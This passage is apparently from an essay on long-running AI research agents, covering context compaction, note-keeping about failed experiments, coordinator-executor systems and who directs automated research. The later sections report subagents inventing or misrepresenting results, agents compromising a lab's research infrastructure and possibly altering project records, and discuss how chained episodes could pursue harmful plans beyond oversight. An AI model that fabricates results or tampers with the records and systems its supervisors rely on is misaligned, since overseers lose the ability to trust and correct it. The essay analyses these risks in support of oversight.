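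Having the warning in context doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. *OdysseyArena* (2026) analyzes 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview on long interactive tasks. In 13 of them, the agent kept repeating invalid actions despite explicit feedback that they didn't work. In 27, it found important evidence but later failed to retrieve it or give it enough weight. A continuing agent can therefore also repeat its failures, despite having a full history of them.

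### Failures that the notes leave out

A fresh-context model is more likely to repeat a failure that its notes don't mention. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, tested how well an agent works after a summary replaces its history. They chose 200 search, coding and office tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped it partway, had one of twelve models shrink the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue from the summary. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by the best model, Claude Opus 5. The agent was allowed no more actions than the original run had needed from that point, so it might have failed some tasks even with its full history.

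The agent finished 52.9% of search tasks when compaction came a quarter of the way through and 34.6% when it came three-quarters of the way through. On coding tasks, its success rate rose from 64.0% to 86.1% with the later compaction, largely because more of the work was already saved in the code. Research projects also preserve successes in a working program or a trained model. A failed approach usually leaves nothing behind once someone deletes it, so negative results depend on the notes more than positive ones do.

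In failed runs, the agent repeated finished work 55% of the time. It did so 18 percentage points more often when the summary had left out something critical.

A summary can also mention a failure without making clear that it ruled something out. In one task, the agent was looking for an article about a clinical trial with exactly seven authors. It had found one that fitted the rarest clue but had eight authors, so it had started looking elsewhere. All twelve summaries mentioned the eight authors. Three treated the article as ruled out and a fourth listed the mismatch without suggesting a recheck, and the agent succeeded with all four. The other eight left open the possibility that the article was the right one. With five of those, the agent used all 39 of its remaining actions without finding the answer.

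Summaries that express too much certainty can also mislead the agent. In another task, a school fitted two clues but contradicted two others. With two of the summaries that presented the school as the answer, the agent submitted a wrong answer after only two actions. Woolford and Suzuki point out that restating the agent's situation in a new voice can change what seems settled. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traces each of 35 failed runs to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, that action followed a particular entry in the summary, and 25 of those entries were either unsupported or contradicted by what the agent had observed.

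These losses also build up in continuing agents. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that each compaction works from the result of the last one and can only discard more. If each compaction has a 95% chance of keeping the record of a given failure, that record has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of surviving twenty compactions.

### What each mistake costs

Suppose that a project's notes include a failed line with probability 0.8, and that a fresh-context model retries every failed line they leave out, once, at a cost of three days. Forgetting then costs

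(1 − 0.8) × 3 = 0.6 days per failed line.

Suppose that a continuing agent remembers every failure but sometimes stays attached to a failed line for four days too long. If this happens with one failed line in four, the agent loses an average of one day per failed line, and fresh contexts do better. The continuing agent does better if it happens with only one in ten, because the average loss falls to 0.4 days.

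These numbers are invented, but they show how much the time lost to forgetting depends on the notes. If the notes include 95% of failures, forgetting wastes only 0.15 days per line of work, and even a little attachment would waste more. If they include only the 36% that survive twenty compactions, forgetting wastes 1.9 days. Adding a sentence about each failure takes a minute, so forgetting is probably quicker to prevent than attachment.

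Each arrangement can make both mistakes, which the comparison overlooks. A continuing agent also forgets when it compacts its context, and a fresh agent that reads a long account of failed work may continue that work, as the agents in Xiao and Yu's experiment often did.

### Restarting or continuing

A team can use both arrangements in one project, letting an agent continue while it makes progress and starting a new one when it gets stuck. Early evidence favoured frequent restarts. In 2024 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared agents with human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Given a fixed number of hours, the agents of that time did better by making many short, separate attempts and keeping the best than by making one long attempt. They beat the experts when both had two hours, but the experts did slightly better when both had eight.

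Those models ran out of useful ideas quickly. By late 2026, the best models in Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal could outperform experts in a single run of about two days, which makes long runs less wasteful. METR's method also needs a score to identify the best attempt, and a team choosing a research question doesn't have one. Separate attempts may not differ much either. In Kanke's study, for example, all eight attempts at one paper began with the same check.

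Restarting with a record of the earlier work can avoid some of that repetition. In the longest search that Chen and colleagues describe, an agent spent 145 rounds on about fifty literary critics without identifying the one in the question. The original run needed another 49 actions to finish. The agent also restarted from summaries written by twelve models. It succeeded with those from eleven of the models, and the successful runs took a median of 14 actions. The summaries reduced a long, circular search to a list of candidates and open clues. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it shows that restarting can help but not how often.

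If reading about failed work encourages more of it, a new instance should probably start with a short summary of what failed and why, and search the full log only when it needs a specific detail. The summary would warn the instance without filling its context with examples of the failed approach. Xiao and Yu did not test such a summary, so this is only a reasonable guess.

Someone also has to decide when to restart. One option is to have a separate model watch the agent. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026) describes controllers that judge whether an agent is making progress, needs more information, is stuck or should abandon the task, but they raised the agent's costs without making it more successful. A cheaper option is to write down a stopping condition before anyone has invested in the work. Some models in TasteVal might need such a rule. Fable 5.1, for example, seldom dropped an experiment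 unless the code had a bug.

### Lines that look dead and aren't

So far the failed line really was a failure. The Basque filter may not have been, because it might have failed only on account of the mislabelled pages. Suppose that in week four the team saw a 50% chance that filtering would help on genuine Basque pages, and a 10% chance of a fault in the pages that would make any filter fail. Suppose also that, on sound pages, a useful approach would fail three times in a row only 10% of the time, while a useless one would always fail. After three failures, the chance that filtering is useful is

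0.5 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) ÷ [0.5 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) + 0.5] = 0.16.

The team is therefore right to drop the filter in week five. In month four, someone finds that most of the pages are in Spanish. The three failures are then no longer evidence against filtering, and the chance returns to 50%. The team may then be right to try again, but a note that records only the verdict won't prompt it to do so.

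The same thing happened on a small scale in the search for the critic. He was Chinua Achebe, whom the agent had tried once, in round 95, and dropped when the search returned nothing. Ten of the summaries included Achebe's name only in a long list of people already tried. The result was worse in another of Chen and colleagues' tasks, where the agent was looking for the name of a yacht. The right name had appeared only among spam pages. Nine of the twelve summaries left it out, and the other three grouped it with the spam. The agent never searched for it and failed with every summary, though it had only three actions left each time.

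A wrong verdict can also reinforce itself. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a stored lesson can influence an agent's later work, which then becomes the evidence for a new version of the same lesson. If the Basque team's notes contain the rule "filters don't help", nobody will build a filter, and the next person to summarise the project will find nothing to contradict the rule.

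Their remedy is to store only what the agent did and how it turned out. For each new task, the agent works out advice from those records, then discards it. They compared this method with seven others, using three models on simulated household, shopping and science tasks. It had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations of model and task. Even without the temporary advice, storing attempts beat storing lessons in seven of the nine. These tasks have clear outcomes and take far less time than research, but the result supports keeping the evidence for a verdict along with the verdict.

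A good entry for the filter might read: "We stopped in week five. Three versions did no better than random selection. We assumed the pages were sound and did not read them. The filter is worth trying again if anyone finds a fault in the pages. We saved twenty filtered pages with the log." This entry is firm enough that a newcomer won't spend days on the question, and it states when to reopen it.

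The assumption is the hard part of that entry, because people often don't notice what they are assuming. The saved pages give some protection, and it would also help if every entry named the data, code and model the work used. Then, when someone discovers the Spanish pages, the team can search for every abandoned line of work that relied on them, including those where nobody thought to question the language.

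## Directing a long agenda through written records

A newcomer who reads a good entry about the Basque filter can avoid repeating it, but still has to decide what to do instead. To keep a project on course for months, a record has to give each newcomer enough information to make that choice, including the open ideas, how they relate, and what the results so far imply about them. Several groups have built research systems around such a record. Typically, one long-running model makes the decisions and passes the work to many short-lived ones.

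### One cycle of a hypothesis tree

*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Arbor, a system that spends up to two days improving a piece of research software or data, guided by a score. A coordinator model runs for the whole project and decides what to try. It gives each experiment to an executor, a fresh instance that works on its own copy of the code, reports back and stops. A tree of hypotheses, stored outside any model's context, connects the experiments. Broad directions are near the root, and specific changes that an executor can test are at the tips. Each entry contains a hypothesis, a short lesson from the evidence, and the facts behind that lesson: the score, what happened, and a pointer to the exact version of the code.

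One of Jin and colleagues' six tasks was to improve a simple program that answers hard questions by searching the web. The coordinator starts each cycle by rereading the tree, including the active branches, the latest results, the lessons so far and the best version of the program. It does this even if it remembers them, because the system may have compressed its context and the researchers don't want it to rely on "a lossy conversational history".

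The coordinator then picks a branch and writes a few new hypotheses under it. In this run, the starting idea was that the program gave near-miss answers that fit a question's striking clues but not its finer ones. Two early proposals were to check each condition in the question separately and to have a hostile checker look for contradictions. Next, the coordinator selects which waiting ideas to test. It may prefer an idea whose failure would clarify an important assumption over the one most likely to raise the score.

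Each executor receives one hypothesis, the lessons from the branches above it and the best program so far. It can fix its own bugs and rerun the test, but it can't change the hypothesis, because the score would then be evidence about a different one. Both kinds of checking raised accuracy on the practice questions, but they rarely helped when the search had never found the right answer.

When the reports come back, the coordinator writes each result into the tree and revises the lesson at every level above it. For example, it used a finding about two checkers to draw a lesson about the whole direction, that the program needed additional evidence more than stricter checking. The coordinator then decides whether to expand a branch, prune it, stop the run or adopt a new version of the program. It adopts a version only if that version beats the current best on a separate set of test questions.

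The best design, which came later, ran several searches independently, kept every candidate answer with its evidence, and chose the answer whose evidence met the most conditions, even if only a minority of the searches had found it. By the end the tree had 26 entries. Ten had improved on the original program in practice, and the coordinator had adopted three.

Jin and colleagues compared Arbor with Claude Code, which ran as a single coding agent. Both used Opus 4.6 and worked for 48 hours.

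| Task (result on the separate test) | Start | Claude Code | Arbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps needed to reach a target (fewer is better) | 3,325 | 3,287.5 | 3,237.5 |
| Loss after a fixed training time (lower is better) | 1.098 | 1.033 | 1.028 |
| Terminal tasks solved | 69.8% | 71.7% | 77.4% |
| Web questions answered | 45.3% | 53.3% | 67.7% |
| Difficulty gap of generated search problems | 5.0 | 12.0 | 18.0 |
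| Difficulty gap of generated maths problems | 1.0 | 8.3 | 20.8 |

The difficulty gap is the percentage of problems that a strong model solves within four attempts minus the percentage it solves on the first. Arbor did best on all six tasks and used about as many tokens as the single agents. The comparison favours Arbor a little, because Arbor used the same test to decide which versions to adopt and to report its final score. Its lead on the terminal tasks is only three tasks out of 53. Its lead on web questions is too large to be explained by reusing the test, and the improved program also did better on two other sets of search questions that Arbor had never used.

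Another experiment suggests that the lessons passed up the tree matter. On a benchmark of 22 machine-learning competitions, the full system won medals in 18. When Jin and colleagues replaced the tree with a flat list of experiments, it won medals in 14. When they kept the tree but stopped the coordinator from passing lessons up to the higher branches, it won medals in 12. The difference between 14 and 12 could easily be chance, but the drop from 18 to 12 is stronger evidence that the lessons help. Without them, the coordinator still had its continuing context, but that didn't make up for the loss.

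This seems to conflict with Wang, Panaganti and Zhou's finding that agents usually do better with records of attempts than with stored lessons. One possible explanation is that Arbor keeps both. The coordinator revises the higher lessons as new results arrive, and each lesson stays attached to the result that supports it.

Arbor's coordinator is still a persistent agent, although it doesn't retain everything. In Samanta and colleagues' MIRA, a new instance takes over at every cycle, but Jin and colleagues don't report a version of Arbor that works this way. A new instance would lack any observation the coordinator had not written down.

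Jin and colleagues also found Arbor less reliable when progress needed a new formulation of the problem that had little connection to the tree's existing branches, a weakness that matters more for a long agenda. In the training-loss task, the tree grew to 150 entries, and the system identified that adjusting one setting at a time was yielding little further progress, but it couldn't find a larger change to make. In the Basque project, an executor that noticed Spanish text could report it, but the coordinator would have to recognise that the finding undermined a branch it had pruned weeks earlier. Arbor's algorithm has no explicit step for reopening a pruned branch.

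### Parallel agents with a fixed score

Anthropic gave its agents a less specific goal in a project on AI safety that it published in April 2026. The question was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. As Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* recounts, several Claude agents worked in parallel, proposing hypotheses, testing them and sharing their findings. The floor for their score was the performance of the weak supervisor alone, and the ceiling was that of the strong model when it learned from correct answers. The measure of success was

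share of the gap closed = (score reached − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor).

Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of roughly $18,000. If the two people worked ordinary weeks, the agents had about ten times as many hours. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic releases. Still, the agents supplied a good deal of the project direction by designing every experiment themselves. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could always measure their progress.

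Other systems are designed to decide when to stop. *AutoResearch* (2026) describes one that uses the evidence from each stage to choose whether to continue, revise or end an experiment, and that can diagnose an unreliable measurement. In one evaluation it had 5 recorded problems, compared with 11 to 27 for other research systems.

### Six days without a score

A project is harder to direct when nobody can supply a score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions from two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect shifts in the input data of a model for tables. An agent running Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate GPU credit to answer each question and write a paper. The researchers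 who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

They rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering, and their opening hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the authors' own early ideas. But the agents responded poorly when those hypotheses ran into difficulty. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The table agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. Its tests were too small or artificial to justify those rejections, but it concluded that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper arguing that.

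The agents gave up individual ideas on thin evidence, then refused to give up the overall plan when it was failing. Other model instances reviewed the drafts through fifteen rounds of revision and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for model use unspent.

A fresh context can rescue a project only if somebody recognises that the project needs one. The agents could at any time start a subagent that knew nothing about the failed approaches, and they routinely used subagents for other jobs, but they rarely used one to start again.

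A software bug in the study also led to an accidental test of context resets, in which the system discards the whole context instead of compacting it and restarts the agent from its project files. The bug forced 14 resets in the table run and five in the persona run. Each time, the system pointed the agent back to its files with a short note about the error. Kirgis and colleagues saw no resulting difference in the quality of the papers or in the kinds of failure. That is mildly encouraging for fresh contexts, but the two runs addressed different questions, and both papers were so weak that resets could hardly have made them worse.

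Kirgis and colleagues suspect that compaction did more harm. The agents acknowledged rules about exploration time and paper length early on, but later ignored them. Both papers went over the page limit, which alone would have disqualified them at the conference. An agent that rereads its instructions after every reset ought to remember such rules.

However, rereading the instructions didn't give the agent better judgment. In another run on the table question, GPT-5.6 Sol read a file with nearly all the instructions on every turn. It found real data, whereas the earlier agent had mostly relied on artificial shifts. But it spent most of its time moving between hypotheses, used up its $3,000 in just over two days and again produced a weak negative result.

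Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Having to submit something may also have pushed the agents towards a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their group are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Newer models may do better. But these agents kept the same context for long stretches, so starting afresh does not fully explain their poor direction.

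A larger study, *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It had three coding agents write 117 papers across 13 areas of computer science, and judged that none reached the standard of a leading venue. The agents wrote an experimental plan before they began, but in 24% of the papers the experiments departed from the plan or from the paper's description of them. For instance, the code might lack a comparison that was in the plan. Half of the papers had too little evidence, such as results from only one small dataset. Kimi Code planned the most experiments per paper (13.2) and departed from its plans most often.

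These failures were easy to miss from the finished text. An automated reviewer that read only the papers gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to a major conference (5.42). When other reviewers could also see the code and logs, Claude Code's average fell by 0.85. A supervisor who steers a project from its polished summaries could overrate the work in the same way. Codex's average score did not improve when Zhang and colleagues reran eight of the areas on much faster hardware, going from 4.51 to 4.26. All three agents used models from early 2026 or before, so the failure rates are probably out of date.

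*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) tested whether research agents would reach the key decisions behind 152 leading conference papers when given background comparable to what the human researchers had. Across 456 attempts, the agents often did not. As in other comparisons of this kind, an agent's decision could differ from the researchers' without being worse.

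### Whether repeated runs add up

The economist Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, both at METR, argue that if an agent can do a week of useful research in one run, ten runs do not necessarily amount to ten weeks. Iyer summarises their model in *Does AI speed up research?* It compares an agent to a robot picking apples, which picks those within its reach, including some that people have missed, and leaves the higher ones. By March 2026, agents seemed able to find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of expert work, but running an agent twice did not produce two weeks' worth.

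To see why, suppose that each run finds any given improvement within the agent's reach with probability q, and never finds one beyond it. After n separate runs, the share of reachable improvements that somebody has found is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 0.7, one run finds 70% of the improvements within reach, two find 91% and three find 97%. Further runs then add almost nothing, no matter how many improvements remain out of reach. A person who works for three weeks may instead spend the first two learning how to find improvements that were out of reach at the start.

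Running one agent for longer may not help either. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examined 105 attempts by agents at open research problems and found no evidence that longer runs led to better work. The association between running time and submission quality was −0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.18. Harder problems may take longer and also lead to worse submissions, which could hide a benefit of extra time.

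The apple model assumes that each run faces the same tree. A good project record is supposed to change that by letting the next run start from something the last one learned. Arbor's best designs often appeared midway through a run or later, after earlier failures had narrowed the search. The same thing happened when Anthropic had Claude work on a much harder problem, the Riemann hypothesis.

### Sixty briefs on the Riemann hypothesis

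The Riemann zeta function describes how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the points where this function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set, lie on one line. In August 2026 the hypothesis was still unproved, and mathematicians had shown only that at least 41.6% of the other zeros lie on the line. Anthropic reports that Claude raised that figure to 67.2% and produced a proof that a computer can check.

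Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* describes a 54-hour conversation, over three calendar days, between one person and one instance of Claude, the coordinator. The coordinator did almost no mathematics. It launched sixty subagents, each of which knew only its written brief and the files it was told to read. A brief usually contained a target, the mathematical objects to use, earlier reports to read, and the coordinator's forecast of the result. It also included an instruction to test the argument on a similar function for which the hypothesis is known to fail, since an argument that worked there too would have to be wrong.

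The coordinator itself inherited a record from an earlier session, which had run about a thousand short-lived agents and left a list of 106 ideas that had survived its tests. The coordinator read what each idea had achieved and decided that none was a partial proof. From then on it used the list only to stop subagents from repeating old work. Nothing in the final argument came from the earlier session.

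Much of the new work failed too. According to the account, thirty of the sixty subagents pursued attempts that the coordinator refuted, closed or never used, and only two contributed the core ideas. In one failure that turned out to be valuable, a subagent tried to construct an object whose existence would settle the hypothesis, but found that a quantity it needed to be positive was often negative. The coordinator reported this obstacle to the person and did nothing more with it for twelve hours.

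Then the person asked for "more ideas and directions". The coordinator reconsidered the obstacle, reasoning that a limit on how many negative values there could be might also limit how many zeros lie off the line. It briefed a fresh subagent to pursue this. Within about three and a half hours, the subagent had shown that the suggested approach failed because the relevant count was always zero. It then counted positive values instead and obtained a proof that at least half of the zeros lie on the line.

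The coordinator expected this proof to be wrong and sent it to three hostile referees, who were not allowed to read each other's reports. One found a gap and proposed a repair. After the person asked the coordinator to "push it to 2/3", it briefed another subagent, which proved the key lemma in about three hours. A technical error then ended the run, but the proof was already saved to disk. The coordinator checked it line by line and resumed the same subagent, which finished the argument in eleven minutes.

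This is a strong example of fresh contexts doing original work from written briefs. The subagent that proved the one-half result had taken no part in the earlier attempts, yet it recognised that its brief was mistaken and found a better route. But the coordinator worked in a single conversation throughout the campaign, and it connected the obstacle to a new idea half a day later. It is unknown whether a fresh instance given all the reports would have made the same connection.

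The person contributed very little mathematics but a lot of direction. At the start, the coordinator said that the inherited list held no partial proof, and the person pressed it to attack the problem anyway. After nearly all the new attempts had failed, the person asked for more. The coordinator warned that learning where attempts get blocked is different from "finding a door", which was a fair reading of its evidence. The Glasgow team also had poor results in its log, but kept working with the sapphire crystal for three weeks because they trusted someone. In both cases, the decision to continue depended on something outside the written results.

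Claude wrote this account from the logs, and no person edited it, so it is partly a record by an interested party. In two places where the coordinator's later summaries had misattributed something, the account follows the logs instead.

### Who sets direction in practice

The companies that build these systems report that people still choose what to work on. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals. Anthropic also says people still have better research taste, which includes knowing when an approach is a dead end.

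OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives a similar account. By its own measures, OpenAI now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. In August, its research staff used 3.1 working days of agent time for each working day of their own. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

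OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produce by type of research work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. This is weaker evidence about who directs the research than it seems, because a decision takes far fewer words than the code that implements it. The coordinator in the Riemann campaign wrote little compared with its subagents but decided most of what they did. The figures on human intervention are more informative. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes over the previous six months involved at least one intervention. So people are steering the agents within a single day's work, as well as setting the agenda.

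Anthropic tested how well models could take over some of this steering. Its researchers collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a person working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. They showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another instance of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had made the better choice. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, the best in April 2026, won 64%.

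This comes close to comparing a fresh reader with someone who has done the work, since the models had only the log and the people had worked through the session. However, Anthropic chose moments when the person was known to have gone wrong, so even a mediocre adviser should often have done better. A fair comparison would also include moments when the person chose well. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone, although a judge from the same family of models may be biased toward their suggestions.

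Both companies have an interest in how people see their progress, and neither account shows how much direction a model could supply if allowed to. They might want to find out, because human judgment will limit the pace of research once models do everything else. Anthropic suggests that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If it is 5%, and models do the rest, a researcher can direct at most 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 times as much research as before. To go faster than that, a laboratory has to hand over some of the direction as well.

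### When a chain of episodes acts as one agent

The systems described here join short episodes with a record of objectives, plans and lessons, and each new instance continues where the last one stopped. From the outside, a two-day Arbor run looks like a single agent pursuing a single goal. A laboratory might use only short episodes, which Carlsmith likened to a succession of distinct agents, in the hope of handing over direction safely. But if the chain behaves like a long-lived agent, the short episodes may not make it any safer.

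Carlsmith discusses a version of this worry from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who said a hypothetical planner is only "one line of outer shell command away" from being dangerous. Someone could put a harmless planner inside a simple program that keeps carrying out its plans. Such programs are now ordinary research tools. In Kirgis and colleagues' extra run on the table question, whenever the agent stopped with time and money left, another instance reviewed its draft and a loop restarted it. Carlsmith accepts that the conversion is fairly easy, but replies that the wrong command can make many things dangerous, and that a system someone could misuse doesn't raise all the same concerns as one with dangerous goals of its own.

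That reply depends on distinguishing the chain's behavior from the goals of each model in it. A chain can follow a plan for months even if every instance's only goal is to do its own step well. Such an instance would have no reason to hide the plan from its supervisors, or to protect the plan if they changed their minds.

Real models don't fit this picture exactly. Carlsmith points out that developers already train models to care about distant consequences to some extent. A model should refuse to help build a bomb, for example, even if the bomb would not go off for a decade. Models also tend to adopt plans they find in their notes, as Woolford and Suzuki's agents usually did when they recovered the original plan. That was right in their case, but an instance might adopt a harmful plan just as readily, and then no single instance would need to hold the goal for long.

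The best reply to the objection is that people can read and edit a written record. If a supervisor finds a worrying plan in the notes, they can delete it before the next episode starts. They can also run the same episode with and without an entry to see what difference it makes. This is harder to do with a goal that training has spread through a model's weights. A continuing context is text too, but it is usually much longer than a project record and isn't organised for a reader.

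This protection works only if somebody reads the record. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in their logs where a subagent had invented or misrepresented results. The main agent had caught all five because it was instructed to check the subagents' work. In the Riemann campaign, by contrast, the coordinator usually read only a subagent's final message and rarely its files. People will find it even harder to keep up with the records as each person directs more agents.

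Editing the record also leaves the model's weights unchanged. Every instance of a model has the same tendencies, so a new one might arrive at the same bad plan even if nothing in its notes suggests it. Supervisors also have to control the system that stores the record. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it uses to train its agents after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Agents that can do that might also be able to alter a project's notes.

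One precaution is to let models add results and proposals to the record but let only people change the objective. Arbor follows part of this rule. Its executors can't edit the tree, and neither they nor the coordinator can change the data or the scoring. The rule is easy to apply when the goal is a fixed score. In open-ended research, changing the question is part of the work, so a person would have to approve every change like the one the Basque team made in month four.
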